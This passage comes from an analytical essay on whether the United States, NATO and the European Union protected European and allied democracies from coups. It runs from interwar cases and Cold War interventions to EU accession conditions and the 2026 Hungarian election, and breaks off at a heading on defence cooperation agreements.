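*International Influences and Democratic Regression in Interwar Europe* (Møller, Skaaning and Tolstrup, 2016) examined Poland, Austria and Denmark closely and the rest of the continent more briefly. It found no evidence that Britain, France or the United States actively supported smaller democracies under pressure. When Marshal Józef Piłsudski seized power in Poland in 1926, the British quickly backed him because they hoped he would bring stability, while the French worried about losing an ally rather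 than about Polish democracy. After the Austrian chancellor, Engelbert Dollfuss, closed parliament in 1933, Britain urged France to soften its criticism of him.

Even Denmark got no help when King Christian X dismissed a government with a parliamentary majority in 1920. He acted partly because he wanted more territory from Germany, and French diplomats, who wanted Germany weaker, had encouraged him. Danish politicians and demonstrators resolved the crisis themselves within a week.

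Møller and his co-authors think that foreign examples mattered more than foreign pressure. Piłsudski did not share Mussolini's ideology, but he had seen the Italian leader take Rome without a battle and expected to take Warsaw the same way. General Miguel Primo de Rivera, who seized power in Spain in 1923, called Mussolini his inspiration. A successful coup abroad can make plotters more confident even if no foreign government lifts a finger. (Direct pressure did matter in Austria, where Mussolini armed and paid a right-wing militia, and in Spain after 1936, where German and Italian military aid helped Franco win the civil war while the democracies stayed neutral.)

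This evidence fits Gunitsky's account of emulation better than Boix's theory, because the democratic powers of the 1920s did not behave as Boix predicts. But the study by Møller and colleagues also shows how much depended on domestic conditions. They grouped European countries by level of development, prewar experience of democracy, ethnic divisions and strength of landlords. The most resilient were ten countries in the north-west: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. None of them lost its democracy between 1919 and 1938, despite the Depression and Hitler's example.

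These countries went nearly 200 country-years without a breakdown, so by the rule of three their yearly risk was probably below 1.5 per cent. The bound is loose, but they make up most of Western Europe's rich democracies since 1945. They had already survived a much more hostile period without American protection, which counts against the strong claim for outside protection.

### What changed after 1945

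West Germany, Italy and Austria are more plausible cases of American protection, because all three had lost their democracies between the wars but kept them after the Second World War. All of Gunitsky's mechanisms operated there. The Allies occupied all three countries and removed their fascist rulers. West Germany had no army until 1955, and then put its combat forces under NATO command. The Marshall Plan gave governments and businesses a reason to stay on good terms with Washington. Germany's defeat also discredited the model that right-wing plotters had copied in the 1930s.

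But much else changed too. Incomes grew rapidly in all three countries from about 1950. In Austria, the main parties of left and right, which had fought one another in the streets of Vienna, learned to govern together. The landlords who had opposed German democracy lost most of their estates, which lay in territory that went to Poland, the Soviet Union or East Germany. Soviet rather than American power therefore removed one of the weaknesses on the list used by Møller and his co-authors.

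The comparison between the two periods therefore suggests that the United States played a limited role. It helped to rebuild democracies where they had failed, and it made the alternatives to democracy less attractive. Whether it also deterred a particular group of officers in, say, 1965 is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on how Washington responded when officers attempted coups.

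### When Washington helped the government

McFaul (2006), in *The Missing Variable*, agrees with Boix that rivalry with Moscow shaped American choices. The paper is much less flattering to the United States than the NATO article he wrote with Person 18 years later. He argues that containing communism turned the United States from a weak supporter of democratic change into a strong supporter of the status quo within its own bloc, which in France was an elected government.

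On the night of 21 April 1961, soldiers led by four retired generals seized Algiers to stop de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. Their leader, Maurice Challe, had recently held a senior NATO command. Kennedy sent de Gaulle a message of support, and the American ambassador in Paris offered practical help, which de Gaulle declined. On 23 April de Gaulle went on radio and television to forbid soldiers to obey the rebels. Conscripts in Algeria heard him on transistor radios, and many refused to follow their officers. The revolt collapsed within days.

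American support for de Gaulle was genuine but made little difference to the result. It is still useful evidence of American motives, because de Gaulle was a difficult ally. He had already withdrawn France's Mediterranean fleet from NATO command, while Challe and his friends presented themselves as defenders of the West against communism. Rumours spread in Paris that the CIA had encouraged them, which the White House denied. If Washington had only wanted the most loyal government, it might have waited to see who won. But Kennedy favoured Algerian self-determination, so he was closer to de Gaulle than to the generals on the issue that caused the revolt. A civil war in France could also have helped the French Communist Party, one of the largest in the West.

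American action probably affected the outcome of a 1989 coup attempt in the Philippines. On 1 December rebel soldiers seized air bases and other positions around Manila, and their planes attacked the presidential palace. President Corazon Aquino asked for American help, and US fighter jets from Clark Air Base, north of the capital, flew low over the rebel airfields with orders to fire on any plane that tried to take off. The rebel aircraft stayed on the ground, though fighting in Manila went on for about a week.

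This is the clearest example here of an outside power lowering the plotters' chance of success during a coup. It also took little effort, because the aircraft were already in the country. Aquino was popular in the United States, and the agreement on the American bases was due to expire in 1991, so principle and interest both favored protecting her government. The two had conflicted in 1972, when President Ferdinand Marcos carried out an executive coup by declaring martial law to stay in power, and the United States kept its bases and continued its military aid to him.

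In June 1987 the United States intervened diplomatically in Seoul. Large crowds were demanding direct presidential elections, and President Chun Doo-hwan, a former general, was preparing to send in the army. On 19 June Ambassador James Lilley delivered a letter from President Reagan urging restraint, and warned Chun that martial law would damage the alliance. Chun called off the deployment the same day. Ten days later his chosen successor, Roh Tae-woo, accepted direct elections.

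The timing suggests that the warning mattered, but Chun had other reasons to hesitate. Seoul was to host the Olympic Games the following year, middle-class office workers had joined the students, and some officers doubted that they could control the streets. The case also differs from the other two because Chun was a dictator. By discouraging him from using force to stay in power, Washington protected a transition to democracy rather than an elected government.

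### When Washington accepted or encouraged a coup

Boix notes that 45 of the 53 countries that were democratic in 1960 were also democratic 30 years later. This figure understates how often democracies fell during the Cold War, because it includes countries such as Brazil and Chile, which lost their democracies after 1960 and had recovered them by 1990.

Goulart, Brazil's vice-president, became president in 1961 when the elected president resigned. He wanted land reform, accepted communist support and angered officers by siding with mutinous sailors. On 31 March 1964, troops marched on Rio de Janeiro. Johnson's government, as ready as Kennedy's had been in 1962 to back a coup against the left, sent a naval task force towards Brazil and prepared to supply arms and fuel. The officers won within two days, before the ships or supplies could arrive. Johnson congratulated the new acting president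 while Goulart was still in the country.

The Brazilian officers had strong support at home from state governors, businessmen and much of the press, and would very likely have acted without American ships. But a general who knew the American embassy could be fairly sure that Washington would recognise a new government and give it money, and it did both. The military then ruled for 21 years.

In Chile, Salvador Allende, a Marxist, came first in the presidential election of September 1970 with just over 36 per cent of the vote. President Nixon ordered the CIA to keep him from taking office. CIA officers contacted soldiers who wanted a coup, but the army's commander, René Schneider, insisted on respecting the constitution. Plotters shot Schneider while trying to kidnap him, and he died in October. Congress confirmed Allende, as it normally did with the candidate who came first.

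Over the next three years the United States cut economic aid, discouraged lending and secretly gave money to opposition parties and newspapers. It kept up military aid, which showed Chilean officers that its quarrel was with their government and not with them. A US Senate inquiry in 1975 estimated secret spending in those years at about eight million dollars and found no evidence of direct American involvement in the coup of 11 September 1973. That finding may well be right, and Allende's own policies were partly to blame for Chile's soaring inflation, strikes and deadlocked congress. But four decades of elected civilian presidents had given Chile an unusually good defence against coups, and the United States helped to weaken it.

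South Korea in 1961 is different because its government was friendly to Washington. On 16 May a few thousand soldiers, led by Major General Park Chung-hee, seized Seoul and overthrew Prime Minister Chang Myon. The American general Carter Magruder had operational command of most of the South Korean army. He and the senior American diplomat in Seoul publicly declared their support for Chang within hours. Such a rapid statement could, on Singh's theory of coups, persuade hesitating officers to stay loyal.

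The statement did not stop the coup. Chang had gone into hiding, and President Yun Posun refused to order loyal units against the rebels because he feared a civil war that North Korea could exploit. Washington did not repeat the statement and waited to see who would win. Kennedy received Park at the White House that November. American officials later pressed Park to hold elections, and he narrowly won them in 1963.

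The United States was no more protective in South Korea in 1980. Chun took control of the army in December 1979, after Park's assassination, and in May 1980 he extended martial law and arrested opposition leaders. When the city of Gwangju rose against him, the American command accepted the use of a Korean army division that helped retake it. Chun's takeover ended a real chance of democracy, though it was not a coup against one, since the government he pushed aside was unelected. Boix attributes the change in US policy between 1980 and 1987 to fear of another Iran in the 1980 crisis and to South Korea's economic growth before the 1987 crisis.

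### Alignment was not enough

| Case | Government's relations with Washington | Plotters | American conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1961 | Ally, often at odds | Anti-communist | Offered help to the government |
| South Korea, 1961 | Close ally | Anti-communist | Brief local support for the government, then acceptance of the coup |
| Brazil, 1964 | Distrusted as left-wing | Pro-American | Prepared to supply the plotters |
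| Chile, 1973 | Hostile | Anti-communist | Weakened the government and welcomed the coup |
| Philippines, 1989 | Ally | Right-wing officers | Gave the government air cover |

The table suggests that Washington protected governments aligned with it and undermined those that were not. This explanation fits Brazil, Chile, France and the Philippines, but not South Korea in 1961. It also would not fit Turkey in 1980, where the generals removed a friendly prime minister. An aligned government could still lose US protection if the plotters were just as friendly to Washington.

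Let A be the difference in usefulness to Washington between the existing government and the plotters, D the value Washington put on elected government for its own sake, and k the cost of acting. It should help the government when

A + D > k

and prefer the plotters when A + D is below zero. In Chile and Brazil, A was so negative that D could not make up for it. In South Korea in 1961, A was close to zero and k was high, because Korean units would have had to fight one another near a hostile border. In Manila A was again small, but D was larger, and k amounted to a few flights.

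Five cases prove little, especially since it is easy to fit such a rule to cases after the event. If the rule is right, alignment with the United States did not by itself protect Western European democracies. Officers who attempted a coup in Denmark or the Netherlands would almost certainly have supported NATO, so A would have been near zero. Their governments' protection would have depended on how much Washington cared about democracy in those countries and how easily it could act. Washington probably cared more than it did in Korea, since a coup in Copenhagen would have embarrassed an alliance that claimed to defend free nations, but this was never tested because no Danish officers attempted a coup.

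### If Italy had voted differently

Italy came closest to electing a government Washington did not want. Its Communist Party was the second largest party for most of the Cold War, and the Christian Democrats kept it out of national government after May 1947. Before the election of April 1948, the United States secretly paid anti-communist parties, and Secretary of State George Marshall said publicly that aid would stop if the communists won. In March, the National Security Council, which advises the president, considered what to do if the communists gained control legally. Its recommendations included money and military help for an anti-communist underground.

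The Christian Democrats won easily, so nobody had to act on the plan. The plan is still strong evidence for the hypothesis, because American officials decided in advance that winning a lawful election would not entitle a communist government in Italy to their protection. NATO did not yet exist, but Italy was already an important recipient of American aid.

The coup plans of 1964 and 1970 came from Italians who feared the left. In the summer of 1964, General Giovanni de Lorenzo, who commanded the Carabinieri, Italy's military police, drew up a plan to seize key buildings and arrest several hundred people on the left. Aldo Moro had just resigned as prime minister and was negotiating a new coalition with the Socialists, who accepted a weaker programme of reforms partly because their leader, Pietro Nenni, feared a right-wing takeover. Historians still disagree about whether de Lorenzo meant to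 carry out the plan or only to frighten people.

Washington had come to accept the Socialists as coalition partners by then, so the plotters were not acting for an American government that wanted the coalition gone. In December 1970 Prince Junio Valerio Borghese, a neo-fascist who had commanded naval commandos in the war, assembled armed men in Rome for a coup, then called it off during the night. His reasons, and how much American officials knew, are still disputed. The two plans show that some Italian officials and soldiers were willing to consider a coup while the communists were still in opposition, but not that the United States wanted one.

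In June 1976 the Italian communists won 34 per cent of the vote, their best result. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, soon revealed that the United States, Britain, France and his own government had agreed to withhold loans from Italy if communists became ministers. This threatened Italy's credit but not its government's survival, and was milder than the plan of 1948. The party had also changed, and its leader, Enrico Berlinguer, said that he accepted Italian membership of NATO. A communist minister would therefore have threatened American interests less than in 1948.

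### What would count against the hypothesis

Western Europe's safety from coups depended on its election results only if Washington would have tolerated or supported a coup against a hostile elected government and local officers would have been ready to attempt one. The 1948 plan is good evidence that Washington was willing to do so in Italy at that time. The evidence is thinner elsewhere. After the late 1940s, communists rarely won even a tenth of the vote in Britain, the Low Countries or Scandinavia, so voters there never tested American tolerance, and no serious coup plan is known from most of these countries.

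Cases in which the United States accepted an unwelcome result count against the hypothesis. Communists held ministries in Portugal, a NATO member, in 1974 and 1975. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had nearly given the country up as lost, but his ambassador, Frank Carlucci, persuaded Washington to support the moderate parties, which then won the elections. French President François Mitterrand appointed four communist ministers in 1981, and the Reagan administration complained but then worked with him. Andreas Papandreou, whom American diplomats had greatly feared in 1967, won the Greek election of 1981 and governed without a coup.

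None of these cases is a perfect test. Mitterrand and Papandreou both proved more useful to Washington than their campaigns had suggested. Mitterrand strongly supported NATO's new missiles in Europe, and Papandreou kept the American bases despite promising to close them. The Greek army was also in no position to attempt another coup after the disaster of 1974. Still, if the United States had been determined to remove unfriendly governments, it would probably not have waited to see how they behaved.

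The hypothesis would be weakened more if archives showed American officials telling Italian officers, before an election the communists might win, that the United States would oppose a coup whatever the result. A Cold War case in which Washington defended an elected government it considered hostile against pro-American officers would weaken it just as much, but clear examples are hard to find. The best example came after the Cold War, in 1994, when the United States sent some 20,000 troops to Haiti to restore President Jean-Bertrand Aristide, a left-wing priest whom many in Washington distrusted. President Clinton had a practical motive, because refugees were arriving in Florida, but the decision also fits Boix's theory, since by then Moscow was no longer competing for governments that Washington disliked.

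## Did the prospect and fact of European Union membership keep armies out of politics?

Members of the European Community and the EU had one coup attempt in about 1,050 member-years between 1958 and 2025, the French generals' revolt of 1961. (Counting the disputed French crisis of May 1958 would make it two.) One attempt is a rate of about 0.1 per cent a year, much the same as among NATO's richer members. But the Community admitted no dictatorships, and it took in Greece, Portugal and Spain only after their armies had stopped trying to seize power. Membership therefore cannot have ended coup attempts in those three countries, though the hope of joining might have.

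| Country | Last known attempt or plot | Applied to join | Joined the Community or EU | Joined NATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | February 1975 | June 1975 | 1981 | 1952 |
| Portugal | November 1975 | March 1977 | 1986 | 1949 |
| Spain | June 1985 | July 1977 | 1986 | 1982 |
| Hungary | None since 1989 | March 1994 | 2004 | 1999 |
| Poland | None since 1989 | April 1994 | 2004 | 1999 |
| Turkey | July 2016 | April 1987 | Not a member | 1952 |

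The table includes plots that the authorities stopped in time, which Powell and Thyne leave out of their count. In Greece and Portugal, the plotting ended before each country applied for membership, but in Spain it continued for eight years after the application.

### Portugal, 1974–76

The officers who overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in April 1974 soon disagreed about what should replace it. Martin Garcia, in *The End of the Carnival*, describes one faction close to the Communist Party that wanted a Soviet-style system and another, close to the Socialists and the centre, that wanted a Western democracy. Some far-left units hoped for a popular revolution. Right-wing soldiers attempted a coup on 11 March 1975. Its failure strengthened the left, and the officers set up a Council of the Revolution and nationalised the banks.

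Western European governments had little influence over these officers, so they mostly helped civilians. According to Fonseca (2012), in *O apoio da social-democracia alemã a democratização portuguesa (1974-1975)*, the German Social Democrats had stayed on good terms with the dictatorship since the 1960s while their Friedrich Ebert Foundation kept up modest contacts with the opposition. In April 1973 Mário Soares and a small group of fellow exiles founded the Portuguese Socialist Party in West Germany, and after the revolution the Germans sent it money and advisers.

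Britain's Labour government also helped Portuguese democracy. James Callaghan, then foreign secretary, later said that the Foreign Office had used every resource it had to support it. *El gobierno Wilson (1974-1976)* (Simões do Paço, 2015) traces this effort through the British archives.

In Portugal's election of April 1975, the Socialists won 38 per cent of the vote and the Communists about 12 per cent. Foreign money helped the Socialists, whose party had barely existed two years earlier, to campaign across the country. But the Communists also had foreign backers, so this money can hardly explain a margin of three to one. The result gave moderate officers a strong argument against radicals who claimed to speak for the people.

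In July 1975 the European Community's leaders announced that they would give Portugal financial aid only if it was a pluralist democracy. In October they approved emergency loans of 150 million units of account (an accounting currency then worth somewhat more than a dollar), after moderates had regained control of the Portuguese cabinet. On 25 November left-wing paratroopers occupied several air bases. Troops under Lieutenant-Colonel António Ramalho Eanes defeated them within days, and neither the Community nor NATO took part in the fighting.

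Portugal applied for membership 16 months after the radicals' defeat, so the application did not cause that defeat. Its leaders said they were applying partly to consolidate democracy. The military did lose one privilege while Portugal was waiting to join. In 1982 parliament abolished the Council of the Revolution, a committee of officers that could block laws under the 1976 constitution. Most Portuguese parties wanted it gone anyway, but Portugal could hardly have joined the Community while officers could veto its laws.

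### Spain and the coup of February 1981

Spain applied in July 1977, a month after its first free elections in four decades. Its right-wing officers had two immediate grievances, regional self-government and the killing of soldiers and policemen by the Basque separatist group ETA. They also had little to fear from the courts. In 1978 the authorities uncovered a plan by Lieutenant-Colonel Antonio Tejero of the Civil Guard, a militarised police force, to arrest the whole cabinet. A military court gave him seven months. Charles Powell (2019), in *The 1981 coup d'état and trial in Spain*, argues that such leniency emboldened the plotters. (He is not the Powell who compiled the coup data.)

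In November 1980, eight weeks after the Turkish coup, some 50 Spanish officers met in Madrid to discuss imitating it. They used an analysis by Spain's military attaché in Ankara of how terrorism and economic stagnation affect fragile democracies. The officers could also see that Turkey was still in NATO and receiving American aid. NATO's tolerance of that coup may therefore have made another look safer, though Charles Powell does not say that the officers discussed foreign reactions.

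On 23 February 1981, Tejero led some 320 civil guards to parliament and took the government and all 350 deputies hostage. General Jaime Milans del Bosch put tanks on the streets of Valencia. Both men were relying on General Alfonso Armada, a former head of the royal household, who had let them believe that King Juan Carlos wanted a change of government.

The coup began to fail when officers checked this claim. The commander of the armoured division near Madrid telephoned the palace, learned that Armada was neither there nor expected, and called off his units' advance. The king then spoke to most of the regional commanders, who said they would obey him. They were more loyal to him than to the constitution. The commander in Madrid, Guillermo Quintana Lacaci, later said of the king, "If he had ordered me to assault the Cortes, I would have done so".

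The plotters also fell out. Shortly after midnight Armada went to the parliament and told Tejero that he meant to lead a coalition including Socialists and Communists, and that the civil guards would fly into exile. Tejero threw him out. Charles Powell thinks this quarrel doomed the coup, and by then the king's calls had deprived it of most of the army's support.

The American response that evening did not help the government. Secretary of State Alexander Haig, a former NATO commander, told reporters that it was too early to comment and that the events were "an internal matter". Spanish media immediately repeated his words. López Zapico (2011), in *Anatomía de «un asunto interno»*, thinks Haig simply spoke without knowing much about the situation. The State Department's Spain specialist later recalled preparing advice for Haig to stress American support for Spanish democracy, but Haig's staff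 would not let him deliver it.

President Reagan's silence is harder to explain as a slip. Many foreign leaders telephoned the king during the night. Reagan stayed up until after ten in Washington, more than two hours after the king had condemned the coup on television, but he did not call until the next afternoon, Madrid time, and the call lasted three minutes. López Zapico concludes that the US government had chosen to wait and see who won.

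Some Spanish writers accuse the United States of backing the plot, but the embassy's cables do not support this. Two weeks before the coup, Ambassador Terence Todman called it inconceivable that the king would act outside the constitution, and reported that his own military contacts showed no sign of supporting intervention. López Zapico thinks the Americans may have learned shortly beforehand that something was coming, but not the details.

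Papers that the Spanish government declassified in February 2026 show how hard the US government then worked to repair the damage. *The 23F papers* (González 2026) describes a State Department statement, a letter of congratulation from Haig, and letters from Reagan to the king and the new prime minister, all within five days. By then the coup had already failed, even though the United States had declined to oppose it publicly while it was happening. This is strong evidence that Spanish democracy did not depend on American protection that night.

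Spain joined NATO in May 1982, but some officers kept plotting. That October the authorities stopped three officers who planned to storm the royal and prime ministerial palaces and install a junta under Milans. They disrupted another plot in June 1985, the month Spain signed its treaty of accession to the Community. Between the two plots, the Socialist government carried out its main reform, a law of January 1984 that placed the Joint Chiefs of Staff under the prime minister. Civilian judges also lengthened the sentences that a military court had given the 1981 plotters, raising Armada's from six years to 30.

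Soler i Lecha, Miralles and colleagues (2006), in *Drawing Lessons from Turkey's and Spain's Security Sector Reforms for the Mediterranean*, call domestic pressure crucial in Spain, and give NATO a "modernising" role and the Community a more "democratising" one. That seems about right, although the prospect of Community membership did not deter men like Tejero, who despised the new constitution. It may have mattered more to respectable people tempted by a milder form of military intervention. In 1980 politicians and journalists openly discussed a "national salvation" government under General Armada, who sounded out two leading Socialists about joining. A cabinet formed under army pressure would have endangered Spain's application, as the freezing of Greece's association agreement had shown. That this risk influenced them is an inference from their interests, not from their own words.

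### The armies of Central and Eastern Europe

Communist governments left behind armies that did not stage coups but were not used to obeying elected civilians. The ruling party had controlled them through party cells and political officers, and the defence ministries had hardly any civilian staff. Once the party lost power, it was often unclear whether a general answered to the president, the minister or parliament.

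In its *Study on NATO Enlargement* (1995), NATO expected new members to have placed their forces under democratic and civilian control and to have tried to settle disputes with their neighbours. It set no fixed list of tests and promised nobody an invitation. This gave candidates reason to do more than the minimum, but it also meant the allies could overlook failings in a country they wanted to admit.

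Poland had the most serious quarrel. In September 1994 President Lech Wałęsa dined with senior commanders at the Drawsko training ground and asked whether they had confidence in the defence minister, Piotr Kołodziejczyk. Nearly all said no, and Wałęsa dismissed him within weeks. The chief of the general staff, Tadeusz Wilecki, wanted to answer to the president and keep the ministry out of military planning. Generals had helped to bring down a minister, but this was not a coup, because nobody tried to overthrow the chief executive.

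NATO officials warned the Poles that such behaviour would hurt their chances of joining. A law that took effect in 1996 put the general staff under the defence minister, and a new president removed Wilecki in March 1997, four months before NATO invited Poland to join. Hungary moved more slowly, merging its general staff into the defence ministry in 2001, two years after joining NATO.

The EU paid less attention to armies than NATO did. *The Impact of EU Conditionality on Democratisation in Turkey* (Özkurt 2016) points out that EU law contains no rules on civilian control of the armed forces. The European Commission, the EU's executive, interpreted the Copenhagen criteria for membership as requiring such control and set out its demands in regular reports on each candidate. For the Central European countries, these reports focused far more on courts, minorities and corruption than on armies,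 partly because NATO was already dealing with them.

### Reiter's objection

In *Why NATO Enlargement Does Not Spread Democracy* (2001), the political scientist Dan Reiter argued that NATO membership had not made countries democratic during the Cold War, when Portugal, Greece and Turkey all spent years under authoritarian rule inside the alliance. He thought Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, which joined in 1999, were already committed to democracy and would have remained so without joining. He doubted that the promise of membership would do much for democracy in the countries next in line. Since enlargement also strained relations with Russia, he considered spreading democracy a poor reason to expand the alliance.

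His Cold War evidence is weaker than it looks, because NATO did not then make democracy a condition of entry. Greece and Turkey therefore provide little evidence about whether an alliance can keep armies out of politics by withholding membership until applicants reform.

Rachel Epstein answered the rest of the argument in *NATO Enlargement and the Spread of Democracy* (2005), mainly using the case of Poland. Democracy had popular support there, but it was still unsettled who commanded the generals, and politicians had been willing to seek the army's support against one another. In Epstein's account, NATO's demands helped civilians agree that the army must answer to a minister. They also discredited the idea that Poland needed a self-sufficient force directed by its own commanders.

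The timing of Poland's reforms supports Epstein on the defence ministry and Reiter on coups. Poland made the reforms when NATO was asking for them and before NATO invited it to join. But the ten former communist countries that joined NATO in 1999 and 2004 had no coup attempts in about 114 country-years of independence between 1990 and their entry. By the rule of three, their yearly risk could still have been as high as 2.6 per cent, so joining may have reduced it.

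Selection makes the members' record look even better, because NATO and the EU admitted the countries whose security forces caused the least trouble. In Serbia, which has joined neither, members of a special police unit took part in the 2003 murder of the prime minister, Zoran Đinđić.

### Turkey as a candidate

Turkey is a better test of EU influence because its army had repeatedly overthrown governments while the country was in NATO. The EU recognised Turkey as a candidate in December 1999 and made the army's political role an obstacle to entry. The EU mainly targeted the National Security Council, because the 1982 constitution obliged the cabinet to give the council's decisions priority.

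In October 2001 parliament amended the constitution to add civilian members and reduce the council to an advisory role. A package of laws in the summer of 2003 cut the council's meetings from monthly to every two months and ended the chief of the general staff's power to summon it. The secretariat lost the power to check whether ministries were following the council's recommendations, and the secretary-general no longer had to be a general or admiral. A diplomat, Yiğit Alpogan, became the first civilian in the post. In 2004 parliament abolished the State Security Courts and removed the general staff's representative from the board that supervised universities. The EU opened membership talks in October 2005.

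*Motives for reforms on civil–military relations in Turkey* (Güler and Bölücek, 2016) examines the reasons given for Turkey's civil–military reforms in parliamentary debates and in the official explanations attached to each bill. EU accession was the main reason given, followed by strengthening democracy. When parliament limited the reforms, for example by exempting promotions from court review, the stated reason was usually to protect military discipline and leave the army some authority over its own affairs.

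The Justice and Development Party (AKP), which came to power in 2002, had strong reasons apart from EU membership to weaken the generals, because its roots were in the Islamist movement that the army had driven from office in 1997. *Democratic Control and Military Effectiveness of the Turkish Armed Forces* (Eldem 2017) describes how the party used the accession process to protect itself from the army. It could present each reform as a European requirement, which made it awkward for the officers to object because they had publicly supported membership. Many of them saw membership as the completion of the westernising project of Kemal Atatürk, the republic's founder.

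So the EU's offer mattered even if the AKP was using it for its own ends. Without that justification, an Islamist-leaning government that attacked the army's privileges would have run a much higher risk of a coup. The prospect of membership gave the officers a reason not to stage one, because they shared that goal and would have had to abandon it.

Özkurt is more sceptical and calls the EU only a "triggering factor" that hardly achieved a complete transformation. She divides 1999 to 2008 into three periods and rates European and domestic conditions in each as high or low. From 1999 to 2002 the EU offered large and credible rewards, but a divided coalition government delivered only partial reform. From 2002 to 2005 the rewards were still credible, the AKP governed alone, and reform went much further. After 2005 both the EU and Turkey lost interest.

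The comparison between her first two periods is the most useful, because the EU's offer was strong in both and the main change was in the Turkish government. It suggests that the offer produced large reforms only when a government wanted them. Erdem (2011) compares Spain, Poland and Turkey in *European Integration and Democratic Consolidation* and reaches a compatible conclusion, that the EU's influence depended on both a clear prospect of membership and politics inside the candidate country.

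In December 2006 the EU suspended membership talks with Turkey on eight subjects because of a dispute over Cyprus. On 27 April 2007 the Turkish general staff posted a warning on its website to try to stop the AKP's candidate for president, Abdullah Gül. The prime minister had given way to the generals in 1997, but this time the governing AKP called an early election, raised its share of the vote from 34 to 47 per cent, and made Gül president.

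Özkurt treats the warning as proof that the army still felt entitled to intervene, and it plainly did. But the outcome showed that the army could no longer get its way with a statement. The reforms of 2001 to 2004 had taken away its institutional means of pressure, and voters had backed the government. It is hard to say which mattered more, although ten years earlier the government might not have risked an election against the army's wishes.

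According to Eldem, domestic struggles drove most of the changes in the army's position after 2007. The AKP and its allies in the movement of the preacher Fethullah Gülen used a series of trials to remove officers. In September 2012 a court convicted 331 serving and retired military personnel of plotting a coup. The case collapsed in 2015 because the evidence was fabricated. Civilians had gained control over senior appointments, but they had done so through unfair trials that divided the officer corps. The elected government was itself becoming less democratic.

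The coup attempt of July 2016 came when few Turks still expected to join the EU. This is weak evidence that the prospect of membership had been restraining the army, because that prospect had already been fading for almost ten years. The quarrel between President Erdoğan and the Gülen movement, which became public in 2013, is also a more direct explanation for the attempt.

### Elected leaders inside the Union

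Hungary and Poland had no coups after 2004 and their soldiers stayed out of politics, but elected governments in both countries weakened the limits on their own power, a process known as democratic backsliding. Viktor Orbán won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010 and used them to rewrite the constitution and electoral law and to tighten his hold over courts and media. Poland's Law and Justice party, in office from 2015 to 2023, took control of the body that nominates judges.

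Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union is the main instrument against a member that breaks the Union's democratic standards. With the European Parliament's consent, four-fifths of the other governments (21 of 26) can declare a clear risk of a serious breach. The declaration carries no penalty. To suspend a country's voting rights, the leaders of all the other members must first agree that a serious and persistent breach exists, and a qualified majority of governments can then impose the suspension. The article does not allow the others to expel a member.

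The Commission started the procedure against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament started it against Hungary in September 2018. Ministers held hearings in both cases but never voted on even the declaration of risk. Hungary and Poland had promised to protect each other, so the unanimous vote was expected to fail. The Commission closed the Polish case in 2024, after a change of government.

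The EU has found it easier to withhold money from member governments than to suspend their voting rights. A regulation on budget conditionality, in force since January 2021, allows the Council, which represents the member governments, to suspend payments if at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, agree. One friendly government therefore cannot block a suspension. Because the regulation protects the budget rather than democracy as such, the Commission has to show that a breach of the rule of law harms EU spending or seriously threatens to do so. A government that censored newspapers but kept honest accounts would probably keep its payments.

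The Council used the regulation against Hungary in December 2022 and froze about 6.3 billion euros over corruption and public contracts. Separate conditions on other funds held up much more. When Hungary voted in April 2026, the EU was still blocking over 17 billion euros, according to bne IntelliNews' *Tisza victory puts Hungary back on a European path, within limits*. That is about 8 per cent of Hungary's annual national income.

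The EU did not apply this pressure consistently. In December 2023 the Commission released about 10 billion euros to Hungary the day before a summit where Orbán could veto membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission said Hungary had met the conditions by reforming its courts. Many members of the European Parliament thought Orbán had agreed not to use his veto in exchange for the money, and the Parliament sued the Commission.

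Poland's Law and Justice party lost its majority in October 2023, while the EU was withholding tens of billions of euros from the country. In February 2024, two months after Donald Tusk became prime minister, the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion. It relied largely on Tusk's plan for reforming the courts, because a president allied with the old government could still veto the necessary laws. The EU was rewarding Poles for changing their government before the new government had repaired much.

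Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 after 16 years in power and conceded the same night. With nearly all the ballots counted, Péter Magyar's centre-right Tisza party had 53.6 per cent of the vote and Orbán's Fidesz had 37.8 per cent, according to RFE/RL's *Hungarian Opposition Leader Magyar Scores Landslide Win To Oust Orban*. The electoral system favours the winner and gave Tisza the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution, with 138 of 199 seats on the near-final count (Gizińska 2026, *Elections in Hungary*). Magyar could therefore undo the laws that Orbán had passed with a two-thirds majority.

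The new government moved quickly to recover the money. Magyar reached a political agreement with Commission President Ursula von der Leyen in May, and parliament passed more than 100 laws, many of them against corruption. On 31 August a minister announced that Hungary had met the conditions for about 10 billion euros in recovery funds (Xinhua, *Hungary meets conditions to unlock 10 bln euros in EU recovery funds*, 2026). On 13 October the Council ended the 2022 measures and released 4.2 billion euros (Euronews, *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn*, 2026). The remaining 2.1 billion or so of the original sum had lapsed, because the EU cancels suspended money that a country does not recover in time.

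It is unclear how much the sanctions contributed to Orbán's defeat. Hungary's economy had stagnated, and the freeze allowed Magyar to make the return of EU money one of his main promises. But voters were also angry about prices, corruption and public services. Orbán had won votes for years by quarrelling with Brussels, including in the April 2022 election, and he had governed for more than 12 years before the Council froze any funds.

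In both countries, the sanctions worked by giving voters a reason to change their government, to the extent that they worked at all. A junta could cancel the election. But it would probably have fewer allies among the other member governments than Orbán had, so the unanimous vote under Article 7 might be easier to win against a junta than against an elected prime minister.

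## What do statistical studies find about outside ties and coups?

Foreign governments deterred officers from staging a coup in some crises and encouraged them in others. Statistical studies compare many countries over several decades to try to establish which effect is more common, and the answer depends heavily on the kind of outside tie.

| Outside tie | Countries and years | Outcome measured | Difference in countries with the tie |
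|---|---|---|---|
| Defence cooperation agreement | 160 countries, 1980–2010 | Coup attempts | Less than half the odds |
| Defence pact | 160 countries, 1980–2010 | Coup attempts | None, or higher odds |
| American troops in the country | 1951–2019 | Coups | Lower risk |
| American training of officers | 189 countries, 1970–2009 | Attempts backed by the military | About double the odds |
| American, French or British sponsorship | Dictatorships, 1946–2010 | Collapse of the regime | None |
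| Soviet sponsorship | Dictatorships, 1946–2010 | Collapse of the regime | Lower risk |
| Regional treaty with a democracy clause | 1991–2008 | Attempts, and their success | Fewer attempts, less often successful |

### Defence cooperation agreements

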